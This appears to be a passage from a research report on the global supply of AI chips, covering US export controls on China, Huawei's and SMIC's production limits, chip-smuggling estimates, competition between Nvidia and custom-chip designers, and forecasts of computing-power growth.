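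The 2022 rule applied only to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second, so slower links were enough to exempt the H800. The current rules have no link-speed threshold. They put a chip in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die) is at least 5.92. The density test prevents designers from avoiding the rules by selling more, smaller chips. A second category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

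| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | controlled since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19 | controlled since 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | below every threshold, but separately restricted in April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19 | available to approved customers since December 2025 |
| B300 | 56,000 | about 35 | controlled |

Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to fall just short of both tests in the second category. Its memory bandwidth, which these tests do not cover, was higher than the H100's, so it was much better at generating text than one would expect from its TPP.

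Del Sozzo and colleagues use TPP to compare the best chip available in the US with the best one Nvidia can export to China. With the H20 as the best exportable chip, the gap is 23.6 times (56,000 against 2,368). Allowing H200 exports cuts it to 3.54 times (56,000 against 15,832). The gap in TPP per dollar falls from 5.16 to 2.57 times.

These ratios use the B300's 4-bit speed, and the other two chips have no 4-bit mode. At 8 bits the gaps are 15 and 2.3 times. The gaps have since grown, because Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, 8.8 times the H200's. The calculation is based on what the US allows, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese companies receive while Beijing discourages purchases.

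### The rule on remote use

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting chips abroad had become as important as domestic production. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that China would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

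BIS (2026) says its new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. That equals 758 H100s, 214 B300s or 86 Rubins, little more than one Rubin rack. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between them.

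The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

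Renting AI chips abroad was getting harder for Chinese companies even before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese use, and that B300 racks were selling for $2.8 million on the black market.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7nm-class chips on DUV machines and is moving towards 5nm-class ones. A single DUV exposure prints features of about 43 nanometres, roughly twice the width of the finest wires on a 7nm-class chip. A fab can make narrower lines in several steps:

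1. The machine prints lines as close together as it can.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on their sides.
3. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so there are now twice as many lines in the same space.
4. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Repeating the second and third steps doubles the number of lines again, which is enough for 5nm-class wiring. But the extra exposures slow production and lower yield. Suppose a chip has 12 layers that TSMC would print with one EUV exposure each, and SMIC uses three DUV exposures instead. That adds 24 exposures. If each added exposure ruins 0.5% of the dies, SMIC loses 11% of its output to the extra steps alone, and at 1% it loses 21%.

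SMIC publishes neither its yields nor its wafer costs. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. The table applies the defect density implied by that figure to larger dies, using the formulas from the section on manufacturing costs.

| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950, one of two dies | about 400 mm² | 35% | 51 |
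| Ascend 910C, one of two dies | about 665 mm² | 18% | 14 |
| Largest printable die | about 800 mm² | 12% | 8 |

This probably explains why Huawei made the dies of its 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, so much smaller than those of the 910C. At TSMC's assumed density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 67% of 400 mm² dies would work. A SMIC die would therefore cost almost twice as much even if both foundries' wafers cost the same. Switching off faulty cores would raise both yields and narrow the difference.

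SMIC's transistors are also less dense. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20%, and expects the company to remain no more advanced than the 5nm class until at least the end of the decade.

Wafer supply is a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for chips at 7nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at the low yields in the table, the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would take fewer than 9,000 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses.

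### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as an H100, and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. Huawei sells it in two versions. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with only 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which suits processing inputs. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second, which suits generating text. Epoch AI estimates that both are slower than the 910C, which it counts as 0.76 of an H100.

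Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 chips over optical cables, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. Another, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192, but data travelling between distant chips will have to cross shared parts of the network that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this larger system works.

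Memory limits Huawei's output. In late 2024, before the export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from. The last column is calculated from the chips' speeds and adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
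|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out during 2026. The total computing power is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and at most 6% even at the extremes of its ranges. The number of chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, but the split between chip types is much less certain.

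China's main hope for replacing foreign memory is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, is also starting production. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and a smaller share of the stacks work.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But it would get 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, up from 2.7 times, as it moved to faster chips. The 1% figure leaves out chips that do not use HBM, such as the 950PR, although these make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Chinese industry could probably do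 somewhat better than 1% by making more of these chips, but they generate text more slowly.

Huawei has also changed its plans since publishing the roadmap used in many of these comparisons. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the performance gap between the best American and Chinese chips to grow from about 5 times to 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI gives a similar figure of 17.5, which is Rubin's speed divided by the Ascend 950's. But Huawei presented an accelerated roadmap in September 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports a planned cluster of 15,488 chips that performs 120 million trillion operations per second, or about 7,700 trillion per chip. If Huawei means 4-bit operations and delivers the chip on time, Rubin would be 4.5 times as fast.

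Other Chinese designers include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of domestic AI computing power to Huawei, which would leave these companies with roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. They compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so their growth will partly limit Huawei's.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

The smuggling estimate mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two calculations of how much computing power had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

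One estimate of chip smuggling to China starts with chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and press investigations describe cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light, most likely 25%. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled. The result depends heavily on that share: if 150,000 H100-equivalents of the known cases were real, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, but 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Two cases, involving servers from Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the recorded amount, and courts have not yet settled most of the allegations.

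The other calculation starts from sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of vendors, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips.

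The think tank CNAS and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk have made similar estimates. The table gives H100-equivalents with 90% ranges.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | not estimated | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | not estimated | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

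Epoch AI's medians are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers handled more of the newer, faster chips. The agreement between the estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its vendor calculation.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If this figure is the power of whole data centres, and they use twice the chips' rated power, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s, or to enough B200s to equal 1.7 million H100s. The report was published in December 2026, so its figure may include another year of smuggling.

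### What satellite images show at Horinger

Estimates of chip production are easier to trust if the chips are found in data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The researchers counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment a building can hold.

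The researchers excluded one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI servers. Blurred fan blades and water vapour over the cooling towers suggested that three of the four finished AI buildings were running. The researchers then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

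That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world by computing power. The researchers searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison shows how far China trails in the size of its largest sites, which matters most for training one very large model. It is a poorer guide to China's total computing power, because Horinger had used only 11% of the 910Cs sold.

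Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power used by the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's GB200 systems would need less than 0.8 kilowatts for the same computing power, based on the overheads given earlier. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below the current capacity of Colossus 2.

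### Do the controls hold China back?

The best evidence that export controls constrain Chinese chipmakers is the design of Huawei's products. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory in place of HBM, and its new dies are smaller than its old ones. When Huawei could get foreign parts, it used them. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean HBM, and Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The new BIS rule makes it harder for foundries to accept such orders by limiting how they can show that an unapproved customer's chip is not controlled.

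Chinese developers' behaviour also suggests that domestic chips are not good substitutes for Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese buyers have also paid smugglers well above list price for restricted chips.

Those who think the controls speed up domestic substitutes can point to sales. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI GPU market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Shilov reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that customers and developers who get used to domestic hardware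 and software will have little reason to return to Nvidia.

The software is improving as more people use it. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the controls to Britain's export ban on textile machinery, which did not stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. But that spread took decades, and supporters of the controls mostly want to keep a lead for a few years.

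Both sides can be right, because Huawei can win a larger share of the Chinese market while China falls further behind in total computing power. The effect of American controls is also hard to separate from that of Chinese policy, because Beijing has pushed for domestic chips throughout and restricted the H20 after the US allowed sales to resume.

The practical disagreement is over whether to sell China more Nvidia chips. In the short run, these sales would probably add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's output, since Huawei can already sell every chip it has the memory to make. About 880,000 H200s would match Huawei's entire 2026 production. In the long run, the sales could slow Huawei by taking away customers and the developers who find faults in its software. Controls on HBM and EUV lithography machines avoid this trade-off because the resulting shortages limit how many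 customers Huawei can supply, whereas a ban on Nvidia's chips gives it more customers.

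## Competition among chip designers

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its rivals are growing too. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold to date, but over 66% of their computing capacity.

### Shares by chips, computing power and revenue

Company results allow a rough estimate of chip shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it ships, but around 80% of its data-centre revenue comes from computing hardware and the rest from networking. At an assumed average of $45,000 per GPU, its computing revenue of $86 billion corresponds to 1.9 million GPUs. These probably provided about 6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than a quarter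 of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects for the year.

The Huawei row shows a quarter of the company's expected 2026 output. The Amazon and AMD rows are based on their pace in the second half of 2025, so they are probably too low.

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.9 million | 6 million | $86 billion |
| Google, through Broadcom | 0.8 million | 2 million | $10 billion |
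| Huawei | 0.38 million | 0.22 million | $3 billion |
| Amazon | 0.33 million | 0.22 million | $1.3 billion |
| AMD | 0.08 million | 0.2 million | $2 billion |
| Nvidia's share | 54% | 69% | 84% |

If Amazon and AMD had both tripled their sales since 2025, Nvidia's share would be 44% of chips, 63% of capacity and 79% of revenue. With or without that growth, Nvidia's share has changed little since late 2025.

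Nvidia's share of computing capacity exceeds its share of chips because its GPUs are faster than the average rival chip. Its share of revenue is higher still because its customers pay about $14,000 per H100-equivalent, including Nvidia's profit, while Google pays its suppliers about $5,000. Revenue shares therefore understate how much computing power comes from custom chips such as Google's.

The underlying chip counts are uncertain. In 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure, and raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36%. Its estimates for Nvidia are more certain. Its revenue model gives 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million Nvidia disclosed.

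By the Herfindahl index, chip design is as concentrated as a market with 1.9 equal-sized firms, based on the capacity shares in the table. It is almost as concentrated as the foundry business (1.7) and more concentrated than HBM (2.6).

### Who owns and who uses the chips

Nvidia's largest customers are also its most serious competitors. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American "hyperscalers" (the companies with the largest data centres), together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Oracle have their own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

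The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading developers in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
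| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, roughly 30% of the world's capacity. DeepMind used about a third of what Google owned. The rest served Google's cloud customers and its other products, such as search and advertising.

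### Nvidia's advantages

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, is the advantage its rivals find hardest to copy. It includes a way of programming GPUs and a large library of tested routines, such as fast matrix multiplication, that other AI software relies on. An industry expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Google* calls software the biggest challenge for Google's TPU, because most developers use CUDA with the PyTorch framework, while the people who know Google's tools well mostly work at Google.

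The cost of switching from CUDA protects Nvidia more with small customers than with large ones. If moving to another chip took 200 engineers, at $1 million a year each, and cut the cost of computation by 20%, the move would break even for a company that spends $1 billion a year on computation. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter and uses both TPUs and Trainium. A university or an ordinary company spends far less than $1 billion a year and has good reason to stay with CUDA. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) fits this pattern. It counts the chips mentioned in research papers and finds that Nvidia's challengers are gaining but have not displaced it.

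Nvidia also sells complete racks, in which fast links make 72 GPUs work almost as one. This matters most in competition with AMD, whose 2025 chips typically work in groups of eight. AMD's MI355X is slightly faster than Nvidia's B300 at 16-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge this lead too small to shift the market. Nvidia's links alone can outweigh that lead, since connecting 72 GPUs in a rack nearly doubles each one's inference capacity.

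Nvidia's rack is much less of an advantage against Google. Google connects up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation TPUs, called Ironwood, in one group, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Each TPU has direct links only to its neighbours, whereas Nvidia's switches let any GPU in the rack reach any other in one step. Google's design can be much larger, but programmers have to plan more carefully how data moves through it.

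Nvidia releases a new chip every year, which leaves competitors little time to profit from a lead. Demand for AMD's MI325X, for example, was weak in early 2025, partly because it had to compete with Nvidia's B200, according to You and colleagues. AMD's MI355X held its lead for about a year, until Nvidia's much faster Rubin arrived. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, Shilov reports. But Google now releases chips at a similar pace, with new TPUs in October 2024, November 2025 and mid-2026.

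Nvidia's product plans have also survived a change of leadership so far. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company has chips planned for 2027 and 2028 and supply agreements to the end of the decade. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's real protection is its systems, software and suppliers, and that it is unclear who will choose its direction after that.

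Reserved supply may be a chip designer's most valuable advantage during a shortage. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That would cover more than three years of production at that quarter's rate of spending. Some of the agreements reserve capacity that rivals cannot use. Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand its production of chip substrates for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level by late 2028.

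Nvidia's supply reservations have not kept Google from growing. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, when memory, packaging and wafers were all scarce. Reserving supply seems to hinder competitors more when suppliers consider them less certain to buy. If demand falls, Nvidia may also have to pay for components it can't use.

### How the main chips compare

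The table compares peak 8-bit speeds and prices. The GB300 and MI355X prices are what customers pay. The TPU and Trainium2 prices are what Google and Amazon pay for each chip, excluding their own design costs. The last column uses the middle of each range.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory (gigabytes) | Price per chip | Price per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
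| Nvidia GB300 | about 5,000 | 288 | $38,000–49,000 | $8.70 |
| AMD MI355X | about 5,000 | 288 | $25,000–30,000 | $5.50 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 192 | $9,800–14,700 | $2.60 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 96 | about $4,000 | $3.10 |

AMD offers the same rated 8-bit speed as Nvidia for about a third less. Its earlier MI300X was also cheaper, selling for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024, when Nvidia's H100 cost $25,000 to $32,000. Yet AMD's revenue from AI chips that year was only a little over $5 billion, about a twentieth of Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware. If buyers cared only about peak speed and price, AMD would have sold far more at these discounts, so its results are good evidence that buyers place a high value on Nvidia's software and systems.

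Start-ups such as Cerebras face the same obstacles with less money, and too few of their chips are in use to affect the shares above. Qualcomm, a much larger company best known for phone chips, is entering the market with two inference chips, the AI200 and AI250, according to NAND Research (2026).

### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that designs its own chip pays a large fixed cost for engineers, software, test versions and photomasks. In return, it avoids the merchant seller's profit on every chip. The break-even volume is:

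break-even number of chips = fixed cost ÷ (price of the merchant chips that one custom chip replaces − cost of one custom chip)

The TPU v7, a custom chip, costs $12,000 and counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's GB300 costs about $43,000 and counts as 2.5, or $17,200 per H100-equivalent. If both chips do equally useful work per operation, each TPU v7 replaces $39,600 worth of Nvidia hardware and saves $27,600. A custom design with a fixed cost of $1 billion would then pay for itself after about 36,000 chips.

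A new chip with immature software may achieve a smaller share of its peak speed than Nvidia's chips do. The table shows how the break-even volume changes with the useful work the custom chip does per peak operation, relative to Nvidia's. The fixed costs are assumptions, since companies rarely publish them.

| Useful work relative to Nvidia | Saving per chip | Break-even at $1 billion | Break-even at $3 billion |
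|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $27,600 | 36,000 chips | 109,000 chips |
| 60% | $11,700 | 85,000 chips | 256,000 chips |
| 40% | $3,800 | 262,000 chips | 785,000 chips |
| 30% | none | never | never |

Even at 40% and a fixed cost of $3 billion, Google would break even within a quarter at its current volume. A company that needs 20,000 chips would lose money in every case shown. A custom programme can also help a company that never switches completely, because if Nvidia lowers its price to keep the order, the company saves money on the Nvidia chips it still buys.

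Most companies that design their own chips also need a design partner, which takes part of the saving. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v7 costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and that Google pays Broadcom more than twice that. Amazon does more of the work on its Trainium chips itself, at Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. It still hires Marvell and Alchip, but they earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

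### Google's TPU and its design partners

Google is reducing its dependence on Broadcom. It designs the compute die for the TPU 8t, the training chip in its two-chip eighth generation, and the Taiwanese company MediaTek provides the input/output die. Google also buys the memory directly, which avoids Broadcom's markup of 15% to 20%, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). At $15 a gigabyte, the memory in a TPU v7 costs about $2,900, so avoiding the markup would save roughly $430 to $580 per chip. The saving is larger at 2026 memory prices.

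Counterpoint Research expects shipments of MediaTek's TPUs to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028, or 26% of all custom AI server processors. *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) projects that Broadcom will remain the largest design partner in 2027, with 60% of the custom market. It projects 8% for Marvell, even though Marvell's shipments should double between 2024 and 2027. Google has signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom for future TPUs, so MediaTek is more an additional supplier than a replacement.

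Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that its chief executive, Hock Tan, claimed that another new TPU, the 8i for inference, at least matches Nvidia's Rubin. Peak speeds don't support this yet. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, compared with Rubin's 8.8, although most were probably the older Ironwood. The 8i may do better in actual inference, but Tan has an obvious interest in the comparison.

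Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centres, for itself and its cloud customers. It has since begun selling them to other companies, competing directly with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic ordered at least 1 million TPUs and that Meta is another large customer. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, its largest commitment at the time, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Most TPUs still serve Google. Third Bridge's expert puts the external share at 10% to 20% and suggests that Google may raise it to get more developers to write software for the chip.

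The same expert expected Google to deploy 2 to 3 million TPUs in 2026. Broadcom alone had shipped about 1.7 million by the end of September, so the year's total is likely to be near or above the top of that range.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon has the second-largest custom chip programme outside China. It had installed more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and its next chip, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. Anthropic uses most of the Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that two data centres built for Anthropic held about 1 million of them at the end of 2025. The programme's success is unusually dependent on this one customer, which also buys TPUs.

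Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA are made in far smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's chips, so Epoch AI leaves both out of its ownership data. Meta is expanding its programme while buying chips from other companies, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that production of Meta's custom chips is increasing. The break-even table suggests why Microsoft and Meta have been slower to replace Nvidia's chips. Both have enough demand to cover the fixed cost, but only if their chips do enough useful work.

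OpenAI is the newest entrant, and its first chip began shipping from Broadcom in 2026. OpenAI has no large data-centre business to pay for the hardware, so Broadcom has arranged outside finance. Broadcom plans to work with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for a 1-gigawatt project for Anthropic, so most of the plan still needs funding.

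### Different designs, same factories

More competition among designers does little to spread production across more manufacturers. The four big American designers all depend on TSMC and the same three makers of HBM. The TPU v7 and Rubin both use TSMC's 3nm process, so TSMC would lose little business if a customer switched from one to the other. An earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt production of both.

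While memory is scarce, a shift in production from one designer to another can reduce the total supply of computing power. Rubin provides 61 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of HBM, while the TPU v7 provides 24 trillion. Each gigabyte moved from Rubin to the TPU would therefore support 60% less 8-bit computing power. At 16 bits the two chips are almost equal, with Rubin at 14 trillion operations per second per gigabyte and the TPU at 12 trillion.

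Counterpoint Research's forecast for MediaTek implies total shipments of about 19 million custom processors in 2028. If they were all as large as a B200, packaging them would take 93,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than a third of the capacity TSMC plans for that year. Smaller chips would take fewer wafers, but designers of custom chips will still have to compete with Nvidia for packaging.

Google's next chip with MediaTek, the TPU 8e, could relieve some of this pressure. MediaTek proposes to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging instead of CoWoS, though only the packaging would move to Intel. Intel and its substrate suppliers still have to prove they can make EMIB-T in volume, and mass production won't start before late 2027.

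### Will Nvidia's share fall?

The case for a decline rests on Nvidia's largest customers. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew about 71% in the year to October, while its revenue from other data-centre customers grew 195%. A company with its own chips can use them to meet part of its growth, and Google's and Amazon's chip volumes are already far above any plausible break-even point. Google's capacity is growing especially fast. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured in H100-equivalents, doubled in one quarter.

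Nvidia has made up for slower growth among hyperscalers by selling more to neoclouds and AI companies, but it has helped to finance some of these buyers. Tunguz (2026) reports that in the quarter ending in July, Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and that Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Sales to neoclouds and AI companies are less secure than orders from Google or Microsoft, because the newer buyers may be unable to pay if investors lose interest in AI.

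One argument that Nvidia will hold its position is its scale. Broadcom's AI revenue grew twice as fast as Nvidia's data-centre revenue over a year, but Nvidia's quarterly total rose by about $56 billion and Broadcom's by about $11 billion. If Broadcom's AI revenue doubles and Nvidia's grows 75%, as their forecasts suggest, Nvidia's share of their combined revenue would fall only from 87% to 85%. Rubin should also help Nvidia's share of capacity, since each Rubin chip counts as about 3.5 GB300s.

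While chips remain scarce, Nvidia's share of computing power seems more likely to decline slowly than suddenly. Every designer can sell what it makes, so market shares depend largely on who has secured memory, packaging and wafers, and Nvidia has secured the most. A surplus would be more dangerous for Nvidia. Google and Amazon would probably keep using their own cheaper chips and cut their orders from Nvidia first, while Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for the components it had reserved.

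## Forecasting the supply of computing power

By the end of 2026, chip designers will have sold AI chips equivalent to about 53 million H100s, up from 20 million a year earlier. If recent growth continued to 2030, the total would pass 2 billion. If spending stopped growing after 2027, it would be closer to 640 million. A year-long halt to production in Taiwan could limit it to about 430 million.

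### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January 2026 it had estimated 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months. That earlier estimate fits a single exponential curve to quarterly sales since 2022, so it includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100 raised quarterly sales about sixfold.

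The table covers Nvidia and Google, the only designers with data from 2022. The figures up to 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's January data, and the last one comes from the shipment estimates in the section on competition.

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold by Nvidia and Google | Growth over the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 0.09 million | not available |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 0.53 million | 5.9-fold |
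| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.5 million | 2.9-fold |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.1-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 8 million | 2.5-fold |

Epoch AI's January estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which excludes the later figure of 2.5. The interval measures only the uncertainty in estimating a constant growth rate, so it does not account for the fact that the rate had changed.

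Growth may still be slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data end in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

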